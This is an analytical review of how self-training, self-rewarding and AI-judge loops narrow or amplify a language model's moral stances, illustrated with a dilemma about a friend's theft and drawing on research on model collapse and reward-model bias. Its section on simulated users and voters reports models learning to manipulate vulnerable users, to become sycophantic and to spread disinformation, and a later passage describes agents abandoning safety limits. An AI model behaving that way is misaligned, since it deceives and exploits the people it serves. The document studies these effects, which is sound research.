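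*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence of self-bias, which it defines as the score a model gives its own answer minus the true score. Six models translated sentences, wrote texts that included given concepts and solved mathematics problems. They then criticised and revised their own answers for up to ten rounds, with no change to their weights, and accepted a revision only if they gave it a better score.

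GPT-4's self-bias on translations from Yoruba rose from 8.06 to 14.6 over ten rounds, and Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6. A human rater marked the translations on a scale from −25 to 0. In one example, a sentence about diabetic mice, the human rater and GPT-4 both gave the first translation −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect 0, while the human still gave it −11. The texts became more fluent over the rounds, but not more accurate.

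In another experiment that bears directly on self-rewarding, Xu and colleagues had three open models each generate between 1 and 32 candidate translations and pick the one they rated highest. The self-bias of LLaMA2-7B's pick rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32, and the other two models also ended up higher. This suggests that the error varies from answer to answer, and that picking the highest-rated answer favours those the model most overrates. If the model inflated every score equally, the bias would not grow with the number of candidates.

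If the model overrates answers with one stance, the same process would favour that stance, and sampling more candidates would make this worse. But these tasks have right answers, and the models are old. Self-bias also levelled off after the fifth round of revision in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the smaller ones, so the problem may be milder in current models.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes 72 experiments on self-preference in eight models. In one task, the model had to attach one of two names to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude on 90% of the items. Through the API, with no instruction about which model it was, it did so on 51%. The figure was 91% when a one-line instruction told it that it was ChatGPT, and 0.4% when it was told that it was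 Claude.

The models therefore favoured whatever identity the researchers had assigned them. The effect was much smaller in realistic decisions. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate a medical chatbot, security software built on one of the models and a job candidate who praised one model over another. They estimated that the responses favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced this bias. Average ratings often differed by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

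In Yuan and colleagues' loop, this preference has little effect because all the candidates are unlabelled answers from the same model. It could matter if a developer mixed labelled answers from several models, or if the dilemma concerned AI itself. For example, a model that prefers its own kind would already lean toward one side when asked whether a hospital should replace its chatbot.

### What a judge inherits

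A judge's leaning can also come from its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A reward model is a language model converted to give each answer a numerical score and trained on human preferences. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer.

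In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, variations of "Love" ranked highest for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one. Across the ten models and 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while Gemma-based models favored words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded versions, such as one asking for "the worst thing ever". The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. The researchers found the same split in the pretrained models' word probabilities, before any preference training.

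They then trained small reward models from both families, with identical data and settings. Preference data reduced the gap, but the gap became small only after about 100,000 comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons from another dataset, it narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two families after 100,000 comparisons.

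This bears on self-rewarding because a judge and a writer with the same pretraining probably lean the same way. In the earlier arithmetic, a judge that preferred "report" in 62% of comparisons took the model from 70% to 86% when β was 0.5. A judge with an equally strong preference for the quieter answer would take it from 70% to 47%, and the effective number of stances would rise from 1.84 to almost 2. Further rounds with that judge would narrow the model's answers around the quieter stance. For one round at least, a judge from a different family could widen the spread. (The experiments used very short answers, so how far these leanings affect a judge's choice between two paragraphs about a theft is uncertain.)

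An outside judge can give better or worse results than self-judging. Wang and colleagues improved self-rewarding training by replacing the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than self-judging in the first round, perhaps because it gave higher scores to long answers.

However, choosing another judge may change less than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with people's opinions. For each survey question, she converted a model's scores for the possible answers into a probability distribution and measured how close it was to the distribution of human answers, with 1 as a perfect match. On one dataset, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

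The models largely matched the same groups best, though. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, their rankings of 60 demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for groups that differed by income (0.91) and almost zero for those that differed by citizenship (0.05). The models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. Elle also found that prompting a reward model to adopt a group's perspective did not overcome its biases. If reward models share such leanings, a panel of them will offer less diversity than its size implies.

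Even a perfectly representative judge could cause narrowing. Suppose 60% of people would report the friend and 40% would talk to the friend instead, and a reward model reproduces this split exactly. It then scores "report" slightly higher than "talk to the friend". If the answers are otherwise equal, a rule that keeps the best-scored answer will pick "report" every time. This selection step removes the minority's choice from the training data, so the model learns only the majority's. To preserve the split, the developer would have to select each answer in proportion to the share of people who would choose it.

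### Simulated users, customers and voters

The judge can also be a simulated audience, whose approval serves as the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style chats and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably toward the rest. Filtering out bad answers with another language model during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

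This is drift toward approval, and it may widen the model's overall range of behavior rather than narrow it. A model that once treated everyone alike now behaves in two ways, depending on the user, so pooling all the conversations would show more variety. But a vulnerable user may always get the manipulative answer, so repeating the same conversation many times might show less.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the users with simulated customers, voters and social media audiences, and trained models to compete for them. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. These results also show drift toward what the audience rewards. The rise in populist rhetoric might mean that the campaign messages became more alike, but a count of populist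 messages can't show whether they did, because the model could have added populism to a varied set of positions or replaced those positions with populism.

A theoretical account of this kind of drift comes from Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing what the user already believes. They show that, for a small amount of optimisation, sycophancy grows if the agreeing answers that a model already gives earn a higher average reward than its disagreeing ones. This follows from the formula for the best model under a penalty for departing from the reference model. If p is the initial share of agreeing answers, then for a weak push the change in that share is approximately

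p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing) / β

A small average advantage for flattery in the users' preferences is enough to start the drift, and this advantage has the most effect when the model's answers are evenly split.

Whether sycophancy reduces variety depends on who the users are. Suppose half of them already want to report the friend and half want to keep quiet. A model that gives everyone the same 70–30 mix of these stances has an effective number of stances of 1.84. If it becomes fully sycophantic, its answers across all users split evenly and that number rises to 2, but each user hears only the stance they already held.

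Even the pooled variety can shrink when the users are simulated. If one language model simulates the whole audience and 90% of its characters favour reporting, the pooled number falls to 1.38, and the minority stance remains only among the few characters who hold it.

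## What is lost by copying alone

A model's answers can lose variety even when no audience influences them. If the developer removes the neighbours, collects the model's answers to the theft dilemma and retrains the model on all of them, good and bad, the model learns only to answer as it already did. Whether it keeps its stances then depends on how accurately it reproduces its own answers.

### Losing a stance by chance

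Suppose 2% of the model's answers give unusual advice, such as quietly putting the money back into the till oneself. A sample of 100 answers should contain about two of these, but the chance that it contains none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A model that exactly copied a sample with none would never give this advice, so no later round of copying could bring it back.

The same sampling error affects more common stances. Variety can be measured as the probability that two randomly drawn answers take different stances, which equals one minus the sum of the squared shares. It is 0.42 for a 70–30 split. If each round draws N answers and the model copies their shares exactly, the expected variety is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, because two answers from the retrained model trace back to the same training answer with probability 1/N, and then they must agree. After ten rounds, the expected variety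 is about 90% of its starting value when N is 100 and 71% when N is 30.

This loss favours no stance on average, so "report" keeps its mean share of 70% over many runs. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that each run of such copying must end with one stance, and that a stance's chance of surviving equals its initial share. So 70% of runs would produce a model that always advises reporting, and 30% a model that never does. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, because developers train one sequence of models and cannot average over hundreds.

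It may take a very long time, though. With 100 answers per round, half the variety remains after 69 rounds. With 50,000, ten rounds remove about 0.02% of it. The value of N for a social loop depends on what the model learns. If it learned a separate habit for each dilemma from ten answers, and met the same dilemmas every round, N would be 10, and ten rounds would leave 35% of the variety. But the loop in our example uses new dilemmas each time, so only general tendencies can pass from round to round, and the model learns those from thousands of answers. Chance alone should remove very little of the variety in ten rounds of such a loop. If an experiment at that scale finds a large loss, we should look for another cause.

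### Model collapse and keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues describe this loss of rare content as the early stage of model collapse. In the late stage, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They attribute collapse mainly to sampling error, but a model's inability to represent the data properly and errors introduced by the training procedure can also contribute.

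They prove a version of this for a model that fits a bell curve to a sample from its predecessor. The curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit because its centre wanders.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. Each generation produced continuations of passages from the original text, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity on real text, which is higher when a model predicts the text badly. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, the damage was minor.

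The generated text clustered around passages to which the first model assigned high probability. It also developed a long tail of passages that the first model would never have produced, so the models were accumulating errors as well as losing variety. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. The experiment therefore combines the loss by chance with a systematic preference for probable text.

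Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced each generation's data with the next generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data instead accumulate alongside the real data.

The copying example shows why keeping earlier answers helps so much. Suppose the developer keeps the original 30 answers, adds 30 new ones every round, and trains the model to match the shares in the whole pile. When the pile holds n batches, the latest batch has reduced expected variety by a fraction of only 1/(30n²). The model keeps about 98% of its initial variety however many rounds follow, whereas replacing the data each round leaves 71% after ten rounds and eventually nothing. A stance in the original 30 answers also can't disappear, because those answers stay in the pile.

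Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied plain sampling from the previous model and left the filtering of generated answers to future work. Their result also concerns one kind of collapse, in which test error grows without bound. They list collapse to a few modes and the amplification of earlier models' artifacts as related but separate phenomena.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is about the common confusion between definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work defines early and late collapse, then presents a result about diverging error, which matches neither definition. The distinction matters for values because a model could stop giving the less common answer to the theft dilemma with hardly any effect on its test error. It could also get steadily worse at predicting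 Wikipedia while its moral advice stayed as varied as before. A proof that accumulating data keeps a model's error bounded is therefore only limited reassurance that its values will stay varied.

Models much larger than OPT-125m can also get worse when they copy themselves. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family with public training data, for three continual rounds, each on a billion tokens of the model's own text. When the models wrote that text from an empty prompt, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. Keeping only text of low, medium or high perplexity did not help. The same amount of real text generally gave better results, which suggests that the synthetic text caused the decline,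 not the training settings.

Nakamura and colleagues also measured how much the generated texts differed in meaning, using one minus the average similarity between pairs. For the smaller model, this fell by 10% to 20% after three rounds, from 0.242 to between 0.195 and 0.218 depending on the prompt length. With a billion tokens, chance would produce a far smaller drop. But the measure covers texts in general, not stances, and they found no consistent link between it and benchmark performance.

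### How the answers are drawn

Large losses are more likely to arise because developers rarely sample answers in exact proportion to the model's probabilities. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of classifying photographs of women in healthcare as doctors or nurses. Suppose the training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", and the bias will grow if those labels enter the next training set. A classifier that picks labels at random in proportion to the data will label two thirds of the pictures "nurse", which preserves the ratio.

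They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the trained model's output stays within some small error δ of the bias in its training data. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the model to a growing dataset, they prove that total bias amplification never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model examples, and 10δ with one human example in ten. Without new human examples, as in the loop on the theft dilemma, the formula gives no limit. This proof therefore can't rule out that the bias grows, but it doesn't show that it must.

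In their experiments, feedback strongly amplified gender bias in a task that labels who is doing what in a picture. In language generation, toxicity and repetition grew, and random sampling was much more stable than beam search.

Settings between these extremes matter too. Developers often lower the temperature, a number that controls how strongly generation favours probable words. At a temperature of 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and at lower values it exaggerates the differences between them. If we treat the stance as a single choice, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds of "report" to the power of 1.25, which increases its share from 70% to 74%. If the model copies each new share exactly and the developer keeps generating at 0.8, the share reaches 84% after three rounds and 99.96% after ten.

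So a copying loop can turn a mild leaning into near-unanimity without a judge or any bad luck. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real models generate answers word by word rather than choosing whole stances. For example, a cautious opening such as "It depends" could be the most likely start to an answer even if neither firm stance were the most likely ending. A developer could measure the effect directly before any retraining by sampling answers to the same dilemmas at temperatures of 1 and 0.8 and comparing the stances.

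### What the learner brings

A language model starts each round with tendencies of its own, so it is not the passive copier assumed so far. The theory of iterated learning deals with learners like this, describing what happens when each one picks up a language, a skill or a belief from the behaviour of an earlier learner who acquired it the same way.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, the probabilities they give to hypotheses before seeing any data. Each learner updates these probabilities on data from its predecessor, then produces data for its successor. If learners choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to their updated beliefs, the distribution of chosen hypotheses converges to the prior. If they always choose the most likely hypothesis, they tend to exaggerate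 the prior.

Suppose each learner considers two hypotheses about good advice. Under "mostly report", 80% of answers advise reporting, and under "mostly keep quiet", 20% do. Each learner starts out giving "mostly report" a 70% probability, sees two answers from its predecessor, adopts a hypothesis and writes two answers for its successor.

Learners who sample from their beliefs adopt "mostly report" 70% of the time in the long run, regardless of where the chain began. Learners who pick the most likely hypothesis follow the two answers when the answers agree. When the answers conflict, these learners adopt "mostly report" because the prior favours it. In the long run, 90% of them hold that view.

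The exaggeration doesn't always occur, because the prior has most influence when the data are ambiguous. If each learner sees three answers instead of two, there are no ties, the majority always outweighs the prior, and the learners who pick the most likely hypothesis end up evenly split.

A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is its behavior before training on the latest data. A restarted loop therefore fits the theory better than a continual one, whose starting point keeps moving. Convergence to a prior can either reduce or increase variety, depending on the first batch of answers. Suppose the initial model leans 70–30. If the first batch was split evenly, the effective number of stances would fall from 2 to 1.84 and stay there, but if it was split 95–5, variety would increase.

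Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They prove that a chain of learners ends up certain of one hypothesis, typically one with the highest prior probability among those that a filter allows, and they call this amplification inevitable for a model that keeps learning from its own samples. The proof makes several assumptions:

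- All generations share the same prior.
- They learn by Bayesian updating from enough data.
- Each writes its data from the single likeliest hypothesis.
- Any judge either allows a hypothesis or rules it out completely.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods break some of these assumptions, but argue that the general trend still holds. The trend depends largely on learners picking the most likely hypothesis. If they sampled from their beliefs instead, Griffiths and Kalish's result would apply, and several hypotheses would persist.

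In their first experiments, the researchers passed examples from one prompt to the next without changing the models' weights. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and other models had to work out which objects switch on a light. Over successive generations, the models became nearly certain of a single rule. When the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, the models increasingly concluded that the screen did not switch on the light. This happened more readily when the examples gave less information about the true rule, as with the conflicting answers above.

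In another experiment, a model invented acronyms in batches, seeing its latest ones as examples for the next batch. When four of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, common words made up 93.5% by the end. When only two were, the final share was 44%, though this varied widely between runs. Nobody ranked the acronyms, so this is good evidence that repetition alone can amplify a leaning, at least when a model's outputs are fed back through its prompts. However, a preference for common words is very different from a view on a contested moral question.

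In the experiment that did change the weights, another language model acted as a judge. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO, and the judge ranked the answers by helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer, far exceeding those of the SFT baseline or a model trained by conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. Telling it to prefer very short answers reduced helpfulness.

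The answers may have grown longer because of the judge's bias toward long answers, though the researchers regard the growth as confirmation of their theory. The success of the instruction to be concise also suggests that the judge's bias was the cause. A run with randomly ordered pairs would have separated the two explanations, since only the model's own bias could then have pushed it toward longer answers.

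Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed text from model to model without a judge or retraining. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 generations. They used six models, 20 starting texts and five runs per text, and scored each output for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

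The researchers tested whether the chains converged by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one. A flat line means that the chains end up at the same score wherever they start, which the researchers call a strong attractor. Open-ended instructions led to stronger attractors than tightly constrained ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Scores after many generations often differed significantly from those after one, so testing single answers can miss a bias that builds up over generations.

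This resembles convergence to a prior, although Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have one. It applies to a social loop only where one round's text becomes the next round's prompt, as it would if the model drew on the last dilemma to write each new one. The dilemmas might then become steadily milder. If the dilemmas are written independently, one round can influence the next only through the weights.

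*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides the best test of iterated learning through weights. The researchers retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B in a restarted loop for ten generations, with five runs per condition. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages for the next to learn from. One condition kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model rated most coherent and informative.

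Without a filter, rare sentence constructions declined most. Of the 50 kinds of construction measured, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic syntactic ones lasted 8.7. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%, as the models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung".

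With 50,000 passages per generation, chance can hardly explain losses this large. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and, at every step, excluded the least probable words, up to a combined 5% of the probability. These settings systematically remove rare material. The models' tendency to produce regular forms probably adds to the effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

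In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the initial model mostly stopped implanted traits from growing. Here the loop restarted every round but still lost rare forms, because the losses persisted in the data. A developer who restarts from the initial model might therefore keep a trait from growing but still lose uncommon stances.

Some changes also reversed direction. Without a filter, the structure score, which measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations, as many self-training studies do, would have seen only the improvement. The quality filter kept the score at 0.48 and limited the decline in irregular verbs to 15.3%, while the random filter scored about the same as no filter on structure. A quality filter can therefore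 preserve some kinds of variety that copying alone destroys.

Some of the evidence offered for narrowing is weaker than the rest. One example is a fall in the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones. A less steep drop usually means that a text uses its words more evenly. A model can also lose rhetorical questions without losing a stance. If uncommon stances behave like uncommon constructions, they will disappear first, but no one has yet tested that in this loop.

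### Claims of impossibility

Two papers from 2026 make more general claims about closed loops, both drawing on the data-processing inequality. By this theorem, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. For example, a photocopy of a photocopy can't show more of the original than the first copy did.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ask whether models can improve themselves by training on their own output. They point out that if a new model learns only to reproduce the old one's distribution, perfect training produces the same distribution. Errors in training change the distribution, but the change may be useful, neutral or destructive. Improvement requires some criterion beyond agreement with the current model, such as an experiment or a proof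 checker.

They describe this claim as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They also point out that outside data need not make up a fixed minimum fraction of every round. In their simple model, a round with a fraction α of outside data multiplies the remaining discrepancy by 1 − α. If outside data make up a half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the fraction tends to zero, yet only a tenth of the discrepancy is left after nine rounds. If the fractions fall faster, such as a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, at least half of the discrepancy always remains. A developer could therefore reduce the fraction of human data over time and still bring the discrepancy towards zero, provided the reduction is slow enough.

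The paper's experiment doesn't test any of this. The researchers had 26 model checkpoints predict the next digit in sequences generated by small programs, to see whether language models approximate an ideal form of induction. They did not retrain the models on their own predictions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and stay as safe as it was. They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution over outputs and call a system isolated if its next state depends only on its current state. The agents generate data, may filter it by their own criteria, and train on what remains. By the data-processing inequality, the information in the agents' weights about the human standard can't increase from one round to the next.

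That is correct but proves less than the paper claims for it. The inequality says "no more than", so it allows the information to stay constant forever, and it gives no speed at which the information must decline. It also says nothing about direction. A model that always did the opposite of what people want would contain as much information about human standards as one that always complied. (There is a technical problem as well. The paper defines the human standard as one fixed distribution, and nothing can have positive mutual information with a constant. The lemma has content only if we treat the standard as uncertain.)

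The theorem is even less informative about variety. If the agents chose every stance by tossing a fair coin, they would lose all information about human values but have the greatest possible variety. If they stayed at their initial 70–30 split, they would keep both that information and their existing variety.

Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that retraining can create blind spots. The agents may stop producing some safe outputs, because outputs missing from a finite sample receive no direct support in the next round of training. This is the loss by chance described at the start of this section, and it applies just as much to rare harmful outputs. An argument that safety must decline therefore needs a further reason why safe behaviour in particular would disappear.

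For evidence, they examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and two closed self-evolving systems. They describe agents on Moltbook that confirm each other's false claims, gradually abandon safety limits over long conversations, and fall into repetitive loops. They attribute the loss of safety limits to long context windows, so it can happen without any change in weights. They also report a decline in safety in a small closed society. These observations are consistent with their prediction, but a decline in a few systems can't show that it is inevitable, and a lower safety score doesn't show whether stances became more or less varied.

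Many of the social loops are also not completely isolated. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. In its theory, a model's collapse depends on whether it is influenced, directly or through other models, by a model that has no stable source of data. A model can train on only synthetic data and still avoid collapse if its sources are stable. Neighbours that run on a frozen outside model would be such a source if the model learned from their answers. They would stop its errors from accumulating, but the model would still absorb any leaning they share.

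## How repeated selection favours the leaning a model starts with

Unlike chance, a judge pushes the model in the same direction every round. A judge with its own fixed preferences eventually overrides the model's initial leaning, but a judge that shares that leaning, or is the model itself, usually strengthens it.

### A judge that never changes

In a continual loop that renews its reference model every round, each ideal round multiplies the relative probability of an answer by exp(reward/β). After T rounds with the same judge, the probability of an answer is therefore proportional to

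π₀(answer) × exp(T × reward/β)

where π₀ is the initial model. The initial model's contribution stays the same however many rounds follow, while the judge's contribution grows with each one.

Suppose again that the simulated neighbours prefer the quieter answer in 62% of comparisons and β is 0.5. Over three rounds, "report" falls from 70% to 47%, then 25%, then 11%, and the effective number of stances drops to 1.41. The starting point affects only how long this takes. A model that initially gave the quieter answer just 1% of the time would give it more than half the time after five rounds.

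When the judge and the model lean the same way, their leanings reinforce each other. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the earlier example, the reward model exactly reproduces a 60–40 public split in favour of reporting, and β is 1. If the reference model splits evenly between the two stances, training produces a 60% share for "report". If the reference model starts at 70%, training produces 78%, which is higher than either the public's share or the model's, because training multiplies the model's odds of 7 to 3 by the public's odds of 3 to 2 to give 7 to 2. If the newly trained model becomes the reference for each following round, the next two rounds give 84% and 89%.

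In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two answers zero probability, and no finite reward can raise it. They generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated how each reference model divided its probability between the two. One answer often got nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly balanced.

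However, these probabilities are for particular texts, not stances. Longer answers usually have much lower probabilities because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. Two answers that both advise reporting could split 99 to 1 in this test. The experiment therefore shows that reference models can give one text a much higher probability than another, but not that they have lost minority stances.

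This kind of amplification can also happen without DPO. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop that trains only on winning answers. The model generates K candidates, a judge picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. So t rounds have the same effect as one round of conventional preference training with β = 1/t, which for ten rounds is a β of 0.1.

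Selection has a weaker effect when there are fewer candidates. If the neighbours prefer "report" in 62% of comparisons, choosing between two answers raises its share from 70% to 75% in one round, while choosing from a very large number raises it to 79%.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of exp(reward) rises each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the initial model's answers can reach. The guaranteed gain is therefore larger when the answers differ more in reward. As the average approaches its maximum, the variance vanishes and the improvement stops.

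In the limit, only the answers with the highest reward remain, and they keep the relative shares they had in the initial model. If the neighbours give their highest score to both "tell the owner" and "persuade the friend to confess", both stances survive. If one scores even slightly lower, enough rounds of selection will eliminate it.

To illustrate the theory, the researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show a plane, the generator collapsed to planes within ten rounds. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than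 others.

That second run is the more useful comparison for values, because a developer who rewards only clear writing could make a model less likely to take a stance that it happens to express less clearly. But the experiment used pictures, and classes of pictures are much easier to tell apart than moral positions.

Adding a second curator doesn't remove the problem. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that repeated selection by two curators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model can't simultaneously preserve content across the areas where they disagree, give them equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the initial distribution. A developer who insists on the first two properties must therefore accept that the starting model affects the outcome.

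### A judge that follows the model

If simulated neighbours run on the latest version of the model, or have its earlier answers in memory, their preferences may shift toward the answers it already gives.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a similar process in human users. In their theory, users select outputs that fit their preferences, the model retrains on those outputs, and the users' preferences shift slightly toward the average new output. If the model trains only on the selected outputs, any single answer can become a stable end point, provided no other answer has the same features. At that point, the model gives only that answer and the users have come to prefer it.

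They summarise this as an initial leader winning, but their proof covers only starting points that are already close to the final state. For stances with no features in common, the leading stance must make up more than 87.5% of the model's answers at the start, and the users' preferences must already be close to that stance. A model that answers "report" 70% of the time would not meet these conditions, though that share might still grow.

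In the main experiment, an image generator started with each of the ten classes at about 10% of its pictures. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, planes made up more than 95% of the pictures after 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. The generator started with almost no leaning between classes, so the users' initial preference determined the outcome. The users' preferences also changed slowly, by 1% of the remaining distance per round, so the experiment resembles one with fixed preferences.

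### A model that rewards its own likeliest answers

At the other extreme, the model is its own judge, so the judge changes exactly as the model does. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's own probability of giving it. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model instead wrote out a score using a rubric.

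If the reference is the previous model, the formula for one round becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(log(old probability)/β) = (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

The paper's objective puts 1/β in front of the penalty, but its training loss implies the formula used here. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 exaggerates their differences, as sampling at a lower temperature does. With β at 2, the power is 1.5, so one round has the same effect as perfectly copying answers sampled at a temperature of about 0.67.

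Suppose the model initially responds to the theft by advising the user to report the friend in 50% of answers, talk to the friend in 30% and quietly replace the money in 20%. The table shows how these shares change when β is 2.

| Round | Previous model as reference | Initial model as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 1 | 58%, 27%, 15% | 58%, 27%, 15% |
| 2 | 69%, 22%, 9% | 62%, 25%, 12% |
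| 3 | 82%, 15%, 4% | 64%, 25%, 11% |
| Limit | 100%, 0%, 0% | 66%, 24%, 11% |

With a renewed reference, reporting, which led at the start, reaches a 98% share by the fifth round. Its growth comes entirely from that initial lead, because nothing outside the model favours it.

With a fixed reference, each new probability is proportional to the initial probability times the square root of the previous one. After the first three rounds, the probabilities are proportional to the initial ones raised to the powers 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the power approaches 2. The shares therefore approach the ratio 25:9:4, which gives "report" about 66%.

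The fixed reference stops the growth only when β is above 1. At a β of exactly 1, the powers are 2, 3 and 4, and the leading share rises to 66%, 78% and 87% over three rounds and continues towards 100%. Below 1, it grows even faster. With the same fixed reference, an unchanging outside judge would shift the shares only in the first round, whatever β is, because its rewards stay the same. The model's own rewards become more lopsided as its answers do, and at a low β this outweighs the penalty.

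The arithmetic assumes that each round reaches the ideal model, that the model's judgments depend only on its probabilities, and that there is no sampling error. It also treats each stance as a single answer, but a log-probability reward applies to a whole text. The reward therefore favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most common stance.

Suppose the model expresses "report" in ten ways, each with a probability of 5%, "talk to the friend" in three ways, at 10% each, and "replace the money" in four ways, at 5% each. With β at 2 and the previous model as the reference, the share of "report" falls from 50% to 44% after one round and 35% after two, while "talk to the friend" rises from 30% to 38% and then 50%. The loop could therefore amplify the stance that the model expresses in the least varied wording, even if another stance is much more common at the start.

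The theory may seem to contradict this dependence on the starting point, since Fu and colleagues prove that dependence on the initial model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the quantity in their proof is the model's initial confidence. They measure it by κ₀, the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of the model's own likeliest answer)

which equals 2 for our model if we count each stance as one answer. Their theorem limits how often the final model will give its own favourite answer a probability below a chosen threshold, such as 95%. The term containing κ₀ fades over the rounds, so a model that starts out unsure can still become confident.

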